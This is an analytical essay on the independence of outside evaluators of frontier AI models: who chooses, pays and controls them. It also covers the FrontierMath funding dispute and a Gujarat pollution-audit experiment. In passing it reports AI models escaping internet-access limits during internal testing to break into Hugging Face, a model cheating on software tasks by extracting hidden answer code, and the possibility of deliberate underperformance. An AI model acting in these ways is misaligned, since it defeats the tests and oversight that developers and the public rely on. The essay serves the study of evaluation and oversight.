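# Who should choose and pay the independent evaluators of frontier AI models

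## Who tests frontier AI models today, and on whose terms

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies train them, including OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Before a developer releases a model, its staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or automate AI research, and whether the safeguards against misuse hold. The developer relies for part of this work on evaluators, which are outside organisations that test its models or review its safety claims. The developer usually chooses the evaluator and often provides money, free usage or access. An evaluator that finds problems therefore has to report them to a company that can decide not to invite it back.

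An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. OpenAI's guidance on third-party testing sorts evaluations by the claim they test: that a model has some capability, that a safeguard withstands some attack, or that one model does better than another under equal conditions. An audit is broader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. For example, an auditor might use an evaluator's measurement of how often a model writes working attack code, but would also check whether the company monitors its models as it claims to and follows its own safety policy.

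Most outside work today is evaluation in the narrower sense. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, collected evidence about the ability of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to speed up AI research, but stated that it was not checking compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Brundage and colleagues conclude that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information.

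### Before and after a release

Before a release, the evaluator typically tests a "checkpoint", a saved version of the model, through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual form of third-party evaluation to date. Until recently, evaluators often tested the final checkpoint shortly before launch, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research. Testing this late leaves the developer little time to change the model and misses whatever the model did inside the company earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing got around limits on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research argues that no test of a final checkpoint could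 have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Once a model is released, evaluators can test it without the developer's invitation. METR lists its early 2025 reports on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as done with "no company involvement", and its reports on GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 as partnerships. Evaluators working uninvited choose what to test, when to test it and how to describe their findings. But with a closed model, they generally have only the access a paying customer has, and their findings arrive after the release decision. Evaluators also investigate incidents. Staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI looking into the Hugging Face break-in. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

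### Four kinds of evaluator

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the most prominent non-profit evaluator. It accepts no compensation from developers for its risk assessments, but takes free model access and usage from them.

One commercial contractor is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named as one of its evaluators in October 2026. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites the arrangement as a case of a developer commissioning and paying for evaluation. Contractors were already doing this work by 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, listed Deloitte, Signature Science and Faculty among the outside organisations behind the biology tests in an Anthropic system card. A system card is the document a developer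 publishes about a model's abilities, risks and testing.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs HELM, which scores many models on common tests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which maps the field, uses it as the academic example. University groups generally rely on research grants and their universities' own money, but they can also have ties to developers. In *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Stanford HAI reports that an OpenAI representative cited a collaboration with the Stanford centre on HELM.

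Government institutes run on public money. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They test models before release under voluntary agreements, and OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it was among the first companies to sign one. Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes found safety problems that developers then dealt with before release.

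These categories overlap. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy noted in early 2025 that the British and American institutes had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with benchmarks that its grants had paid for. Readers may therefore learn little from the name on a test report about who funded the development of the test.

### One engagement, from invitation to publication

METR's testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models in autumn 2026 shows how a pre-release evaluation works, and OpenAI's published terms give details that usually stay private.

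External evaluation begins with an invitation, over which the developer has nearly all the discretion. In safety framework wording collected by Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that a model far from any dangerous threshold may need only a check of the developer's own tests, while one near a threshold may benefit from outsiders who apply their own methods. That is sensible, but the developer judges how near the threshold is. Legislators have begun to limit this freedom. From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to "retain" a third party for a yearly audit, though the developer will still do the hiring.

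The developer also chooses whom to invite. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic published some of the criteria it uses to choose evaluators. It reasonably wants evaluators who have expertise in frontier models and in the ways evaluations go wrong, hold no equity in the company, and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

Brundage and colleagues describe the contracts between developers and evaluators as bespoke, with terms that the public rarely sees. OpenAI is a partial exception because it published excerpts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Its evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement. One excerpt defines confidential information to include the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement, and the evaluator must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. Another excerpt exempts research results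 from the generally released version of a model, so evaluators are most restricted before launch, when their findings matter most. OpenAI offers all its evaluators direct payment, usage credits or both, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results. METR's agreement with Anthropic for the Mythos work was unpaid.

The developer then decides which version of the model the evaluator can test, how much of its reasoning the evaluator can read, and how long the access lasts. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" variant without the usual safeguards, and the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. The variant without safeguards is useful because when a model refuses a dangerous request, the evaluator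 learns little about whether it could have carried it out. Reading the chain of thought can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. Kalkar and colleagues point to reports that other evaluators have had limited details about the model and very short deadlines.

Testing is the only stage that the evaluator mainly controls, and even an evaluator that freely chooses its methods can depend on the developer for most of its facts. METR chose its own tasks for Mythos 5.1, including a constrained version of a public contest in training a small language model quickly and an exercise in open-ended research. But it described these tests as a complement to its main evidence, which was information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

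The evaluator's judgement can also change the result. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The final measurement depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts. Two competent evaluators could have reported quite different figures from the same runs, which is a large part of why it matters who chooses the evaluator.

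Developers can review an evaluator's draft report before it is published. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. OpenAI went further with GPT-5.6 Sol, requiring its legal and communications teams to approve METR's post. OpenAI says its reviews check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and some such check is reasonable when an evaluator has seen trade secrets. But readers of the final text cannot tell whether an edit protected a secret or softened a finding.

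METR tried a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies at once. No participant had the right to approve the whole report. In exchange, each could leave the pilot without public notice before it approved the use of its own non-public information. METR called this a meaningful improvement but not robust accountability. That seems right, because a company that disliked where the exercise was heading could have quietly withdrawn.

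The findings are published last, usually in the developer's own system card. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 dated from 23 September 2026 and became public on 9 November, when Anthropic released the system card and METR posted the same text on its site. METR thought the model was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, at tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic made the decision to release the model, and an evaluator in this kind of engagement supplies evidence but cannot veto a release.

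### Evaluators inside the company

A second form of engagement, which Charnock and colleagues call an embedded assessment, has been taking shape since September 2026. Evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents comparable to its employees' access, and usually work in its offices. In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to host such evaluators. By mid-October Anthropic had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and METR is to publish its results.

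OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce, explains in unusual detail who decides what. OpenAI approves the staff members who take part, decides on each request for further access, and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, may disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's pilot, with a team of six over four months, and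 reports a similar right to explain publicly the limits on its work.

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), found the programme much more restrictive than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners and its decision to act voluntarily, but also judged that the programme fell short of the pledge. Under the published terms, embedded evaluators see more and have more control over their own reports, but OpenAI still decides who gets access.

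In the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders asked for stronger terms, including full editorial control for evaluators and no reward that depends on their findings. The letter lets companies choose their evaluators, asking only that they rely on independent ones and embed more than one.

### How much outside testing there is, and who funds it

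*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping study from 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. It classed 68% of the 519 evaluations as internal. That leaves about 166 with an outside evaluator, on average a little over two per system card.

The same outside evaluators test models from multiple developers, and some developers fund an evaluator that helps test their models. The evaluators' money comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. One study found this funding significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce.

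They acknowledge that the map contains only what evaluators and funders disclose. Undisclosed funders could make the true picture either more or less concentrated. Developers also write the system cards, so an evaluation that a developer chose not to cite would not appear. Concentration also does not show that any result was biased. Few organisations have the skill for this work and few funders have taken an interest in it, which might be enough to explain the pattern. Still, if developers simply stopped paying evaluators, the simplest remedy, many evaluators would depend on the same few foundations and governments, and would still need a developer's permission to access an unreleased model.

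Kalkar and colleagues write that developers largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what the public learns and how the results are interpreted. These are separate decisions, so someone other than the developer might make some of them without making them all.

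## What independence from a developer means

A developer can influence an outside evaluator by selecting it, paying it, giving it in-kind support such as free usage or computing power, deciding what it may access, and controlling what it publishes. Owning shares in the developer or hoping to work there can also sway individual testers, whatever terms their employer has agreed. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others, so calling it "independent" means little without saying which ones.

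### Closing one channel at a time

METR does more than most evaluators to avoid taking money from frontier developers. According to its website, it is funded mainly by donations and refuses them from those developers' employees. But it still accepts in-kind support from developers in the form of free use of their models.

OpenAI also kept power over publication even though METR refused its money. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But METR (2026) warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and therefore advised the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Lucas Sato of METR had earlier listed what METR removed from its public report on GPT-5: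 details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of this affected the report's conclusions or tone.

Anthropic had a broader power in spring 2026, a general veto over METR's review of one of its risk reports. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", which could mean anything from zero to almost even odds. Five employees had first given a higher answer,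 and Anthropic had followed up with each of them. One of them never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, although Anthropic had reported that no participant believed the model met it.

Anthropic redacted nothing and let METR publish. It had also let METR disclose that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if the review had never appeared. A developer with a veto can evidently still tolerate criticism. But the public had to trust Anthropic not to use its veto, and METR says it wants future agreements to let the developer redact a review but not block it.

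SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, lets developers ask it to remove confidential business information but gives them no authority to redact unfavourable findings. It states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. But it asks some companies to cover the cost of its assessments, and it needs a developer's permission to test a model before release.

An evaluator's need for access is the hardest form of dependence on a developer to remove by private means. A foundation can replace the developer's money, but only the developer can provide access to its unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators who need access to future models may feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could put it at risk. This pressure can exist even when the evaluator accepts no payment.

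### Why an evaluator might soften a report

The case for worrying about these channels does not require anyone to be corrupt. It rests on five premises:

1. The evaluator would gain from working with the developer again.
2. The developer decides whether it does.
3. A harsh report makes a new invitation less likely, or the evaluator believes that it does.
4. The evaluator has enough discretion to write a milder report without stating anything plainly false.
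5. Other people are unlikely to notice, or the penalty would be small if they did.

If all five hold, the evaluator has an incentive to soften its report.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol supports the premise about discretion, because the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR was estimating the model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR published all three figures and said that none was robust. A less careful evaluator could have published only the figure that suited its client, and defended the choice.

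The premise about invitations is weaker, because there is little public evidence on whether developers drop evaluators who criticise them. Anthropic kept working with METR after METR's critical review, and METR lists its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as a partnership. But METR is the best-known evaluator, and dropping it would attract attention. A small contractor might reasonably expect different treatment, and that expectation alone is enough to create the incentive. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing in which such incentives biased findings towards what management wanted. Brundage and colleagues note that the bias can be unconscious.

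A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. Let V be the renewal value, which is what the evaluator expects to gain if the developer engages it again. Let q be the chance of renewal after a soft report, and D the amount by which a harsh report lowers that chance. Let p be the chance that someone exposes a soft report, and R the evaluator's loss if that happens. Finally, let F be the fee for the current job, which the developer pays whatever the report concludes. The evaluator's expected gains are:

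- from a soft report: F + qV − pR
- from a harsh report: F + (q − D)V

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves DV − pR. The evaluator therefore gains by softening its report when:

**D × V > p × R**

Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that renewal is worth $3 million to the evaluator and a harsh report lowers the chance of renewal by 0.4. Suppose also that softening the report carries a 0.1 chance of exposure, which would cost the evaluator $5 million. The expected loss is then $1.2 million from a harsh report and $0.5 million from a softened one, so the evaluator gains an expected $0.7 million by softening. To remove this incentive through exposure alone, the chance of exposure would have to rise to 0.24 or the loss from it to $12 million. Reducing the value of renewal to $1.25 million would also remove the incentive.

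The fee F drops out of the calculation because the evaluator receives it either way. A ban on contingent fees, meaning payments that depend on what the evaluator finds, is necessary because a bonus for a mild report would add directly to the gain from softening. OpenAI rules out such bonuses, but this is not enough because an evaluator may still want the next contract. Brundage and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that avoid direct dependence on the audited company.

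The proposals for reform act on different terms of the inequality:

| Scheme | Effect on the inequality | What the developer may still control |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body assigns evaluators | Lowers D, because the developer no longer decides who returns | Access, publication |
| A pooled fund pays, but the developer chooses | Leaves D and most of V as they were | Selection, access, publication |
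| Philanthropy replaces fees | Lowers V by the value of future fees | Selection, access, credits, publication |
| Public computing power replaces free credits | Lowers V by the value of future credits | Selection, access to unreleased models |
| A statutory access right | Lowers D, because the developer cannot shut out a critic | Fees, and selection for paid work |
| Licensing | Raises R, because the evaluator could lose its licence | Selection, payment |
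| Back-checks of finished reports | Raise p | Selection, payment |
| A government institute does the testing | Removes developer fees from V | Access, where agreements are voluntary |

In the second row, an evaluator that wants money from the pooled fund still has to please the developer if the developer picks the evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would avoid this problem by both selecting and paying the evaluator. Reformers can also combine measures, as researchers did in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

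Nobody has measured these quantities for AI evaluators, so the model is useful for comparing schemes but not for predicting how often evaluators soften reports. It also handles control over publication poorly. A developer with a veto can block a harsh report, so the evaluator may damage the relationship without informing anyone. Confidentiality agreements keep p low, because outsiders who cannot see the evidence behind a report have little chance of discovering that it was too kind.

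### A fixed fee from the developer under test

Some evaluators take developers' money as a matter of policy. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, at least until the field has developed better mechanisms. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the outcome. It also refuses grants and investments, outside its evaluation contracts, from organisations whose models it tests or expects to test.

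Evaluators have good reasons to charge developers. If an evaluator tests a wealthy company's models for free, its donors are paying for the company's testing. Epoch AI, a non-profit that researches trends in AI and measures model performance, charges its partners at least what industry consultants would, to avoid accidentally subsidising them. Fees also let an evaluator hire staff without waiting for a foundation's next round of grants.

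A fixed fee protects an evaluator from one kind of pressure over its current report, but an evaluator that needs the next fee is not financially independent of the developer. The current fee is the best guide to what the evaluator would lose if the developer didn't hire it again. How much this matters depends on the evaluator's other income. According to Brundage and colleagues, other professions typically treat a client as a potential threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. An evaluator that specializes in frontier AI could hardly stay below that limit, because there are so few developers. With five equal clients, it would get 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that evaluators could take on other work to reduce their dependence.

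### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for the test itself, and own it. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, made up of difficult and previously unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI unveiled its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on FrontierMath when earlier models had scored less than 2%, as Fortune (2025) reported. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

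In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, a contractor for Epoch AI pointed out that the first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not acknowledge OpenAI's support. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. The Decoder, citing the post, reported that they had not known about OpenAI's involvement and that most had believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

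Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, but would not get the solutions to a "holdout" set of 50 problems that was still being prepared. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, and Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open with them.

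None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or misreported the score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported it accurately. But The Decoder also quoted him as saying that Epoch AI could not vouch for the result until it had run its own test of o3 on the holdout set. Anyone who read about the score in December would have wanted to know that the company announcing it owned the test and had the answers to most of it.

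OpenAI had less control over Epoch AI's conclusions than over its disclosures. Epoch AI could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. This restriction made it harder for a third party to check a disputed score.

Disclosure on the first day would have dealt with the worst of this because readers could have treated the score with suitable caution, though it would not have changed who paid for or owned the problems. Epoch AI promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from then on. *Funders* now lists Epoch AI's clients, including OpenAI, which has since hired it to audit FrontierMath's data. A holdout set protects better than disclosure because it allows an actual check. SecureBio also keeps some tasks that it shares with nobody, and compares models' scores on them with their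 scores on the rest.

### Staff who own shares or want jobs

Many people qualified to test frontier models used to work for the companies that make them, and these companies often pay such staff partly in shares. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator's employee still holds $1 million of shares in the developer under test, and that a harsh report would reduce their value by 2%. The employee would lose $20,000 by writing that report, even if a public body had assigned the evaluator and a pooled fund had paid for the work. Assignment and pooled funding change the relationship between the two organisations, but they don't remove an employee's financial stake in the developer.

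The obvious rule is to exclude shareholders. Apollo Research comes close by barring anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. Brundage and colleagues would ban direct shareholdings only for lead auditors and have everyone else disclose theirs. They worry that a complete ban would leave too few qualified people, and note that former employees of private companies often cannot sell their shares at short notice. Index funds are a further difficulty, because they give many ordinary pension savers a small indirect stake in these companies. Apollo Research's rule seems preferable where an evaluator has other capable staff, but a small team with one biosecurity expert may have to settle for disclosure.

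The evaluator itself may also own shares. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI companies, reasoning that it will then have more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a research group, but if an organisation that judges whether models are safe to release did the same, bad news for the industry would hurt its own budget.

The prospect of a job with a developer creates a similar problem. Koivula and Tlaie compare evaluators who later join the companies they tested to regulators who move to firms they once oversaw. An evaluator who hopes for such a job has a personal stake in pleasing the developer, which may be far larger than their stake in their employer's next contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. Where a long period would exclude too many experts, they would let a developer's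 recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question. They acknowledge that the lead auditor could then become a front for a subcontractor who did all the real work. Partly for this reason, they would require lead auditors to sign their findings.

### Objections to the argument

Evaluators sell credibility, so perhaps they can be trusted to protect it. Forum AI, which recruits prominent experts to judge AI systems, takes this view in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*. Its experts have spent decades building public reputations, which it believes makes them harder to pressure than anonymous raters. This argument has some merit. A developer that wants regulators and customers to believe its safety claims may even prefer a strict evaluator, in which case a harsh report would do little to reduce the chance that the evaluator's contract is renewed.

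In the model, though, reputation is part of R, which is multiplied by the chance of exposure. So an evaluator with a great deal to lose may still take the risk if its evidence is confidential and nobody repeats its tests. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's best-known accounting firms when it audited the energy company Enron. It was also earning millions from Enron in consulting fees, and Koivula and Tlaie write that it ignored signs of fraud. A reputation for leniency can also be valuable if developers go evaluator shopping, looking for the evaluator likely to ask the least of them.

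Another objection is that many evaluators care more about safety than fees. People who could earn far more at a developer have chosen to work for non-profits, so a model expressed in dollars may describe them badly. METR's conduct supports this, since it criticised Anthropic's evidence while Anthropic held a veto over the review. But V need not be money, and the same commitment to safety that makes fees less influential could make an evaluator more concerned about keeping access. An evaluator that wants to prevent a catastrophe may value access to the next model more than any fee, and may persuade itself that a gentler report now is justified if it can see more later.

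A sense of mission could also bias an evaluator towards alarm. METR's reports give some reassurance about this. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, even though it found the argument for it inadequate. It also treated GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly overt misbehaviour as a good sign about OpenAI's monitoring, reasoning that OpenAI would probably also have detected anything worse.

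The hardest objection is that an evaluator independent of developers still has to depend on someone else. Epoch AI's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which gave it about $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than nine-tenths of the donations for which Epoch AI publishes an amount. An evaluator in that position could be indifferent to what OpenAI thinks and still worry about what one foundation thinks. Government funding also has risks, because ministers may want their country's AI companies to succeed or may want to justify a law.

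This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats independence from developers as independence in general, but not all dependence is equally serious. A developer can lose sales or have to delay a release by months when an evaluator finds a serious problem in its model. A foundation has no product to release, so it has less reason to want a particular answer about that model, although it may have strong opinions about AI. An evaluator can also avoid relying on a single funder more easily than it can avoid relying on a single developer. METR's supporters include several foundations, individual donors, pooled philanthropic funds and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It could probably survive losing any one of these sources, but only OpenAI can let it test OpenAI's next model before release.

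## An experiment in assigning auditors and paying them from a common pool

Economists have tried several of these remedies together on pollution auditors. In 2009 and 2010, a team working with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who chose the auditors of industrial plants, who paid them and who checked their work. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors reported far more truthfully under the new rules, and that the plants then polluted less.

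### Auditors whom the plants chose and paid

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996, after farmers sued over industrial pollution. According to *Fighting Pollution with Data* (Pande and Datla, 2016), the Gujarat Pollution Control Board then had fewer than 150 technical officers to monitor more than 10,000 plants. The court therefore required the plants that could pollute the most to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured what the plant released into air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

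The system looked strict on paper. The board certified the auditors and reassessed each team every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no auditor could consult for a plant it audited. The board could also decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. Gujarat therefore already licensed its auditors, but the plants still chose and paid them.

Plants under this system reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. One auditor, Rakesh Shah, told Pande and Datla that to win business against 45 competitors he would have had to lower his fees and then cut corners. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a 2013 report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues to the study's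 funder, adds that many of the most reputable auditors had scaled back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one for comparison. The reform had four parts:

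1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. The researchers raised this money themselves, so the trial did not test a levy on plants.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

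The repeats are called back-checks. A second team arrived at the plant unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not where it would happen. The colleges held a different class of licence and never audited plants of this kind, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked. A single mismatch proves little, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day. But an honest auditor's readings should be too high about as often as too low, so readings that are consistently too low across many plants suggest misreporting rather than chance.

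The researchers set second-year pay by scoring each auditor's accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. They averaged these scores for water and for air, then averaged the two. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. An auditor could earn the bonus whether the plant was clean or dirty, so this was not the kind of contingent fee that worries reformers in AI.

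Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of plants under the old system, which let them compare the accuracy of the two systems directly. They did not warn the auditors or use the results to set their pay.

### How much the auditors had been hiding

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Some plants were in fact much cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that auditors found it cheaper to write down a safe number than to measure anything. The old system seems to have produced careless reports as well as reports that favoured the plants.

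The table gives the main comparisons from Duflo and colleagues. The last two figures for the reformed system are the error under the old system minus the estimated effect of the reform.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
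| Share of all readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average gap between audit and back-check, in standard deviations | −0.30 | about −0.09 |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and closed nearly 70% of the average gap between auditors' readings and the back-checks. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more plants just below the particulate limit than appeared there in the back-checks.

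Nine of 42 audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second. These firms' readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the reformed system than at plants under the other. This is probably the most useful finding for AI, because the same firms, with the same staff and licences, reported differently when the terms of their work changed, so the reform did not succeed merely by attracting better auditors. The evidence is weaker for the same firms' errors against back-checks, where the improvement was similar in size to the other estimates but not statistically significant, because far fewer readings had a matching back-check.

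### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that helped run the trial, reports a 28% fall in emissions, a figure that does not appear in the journal article.

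The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. These plants had the most to fear from accurate reports, since the board was far more likely to act on large violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where it found a plant only slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

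In a parallel trial, Duflo and colleagues raised the number of government inspections from about two to about four a year. They report that the board cited more plants for violations, but their preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. They suggest that there were still several steps between an inspection and a penalty.

### Four measures in one package

The researchers introduced assignment, the fixed fee and back-checks together, and added the bonus a year later. They had too few plants to test each measure separately, so the trial can't show how much random assignment achieves alone, or whether a pooled fund would work if plants still picked their auditors. Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depended on one another. If a plant can choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone repeats some of the readings. If nobody repeats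 the readings, a plant can secretly pay an assigned auditor for a more favorable report. If the fee does not cover the cost of measuring, even an assigned auditor has a reason to skip the work.

There is weaker evidence about the individual parts of the reform. The pollution that auditors reported at plants under the reformed system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the comparison group, when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work at a plant under the old system had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at such plants, which suggests that the risk of exposure mattered. The researchers ruled out higher income alone as the explanation for better audits, since a firm could have spent extra income on its audits under either system.

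The trial also lasted only two years. The researchers warn that the effect might fade, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### What survived the 2015 reform

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. The board's leadership approved random assignment, set fees and back-checks in 2012, but needed the High Court's consent, which came in 2015. Since March of that year, software has assigned auditors at random, and plants have paid a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reported that the new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work. The researchers had intended the board to send someone to repeat the measurements, but 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by the organisation that helped fund the trial, found that officials were reading through the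 audit reports themselves instead. A former official said that the board had adopted only the practicable suggestions. 3ie suspected that the obstacle was a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

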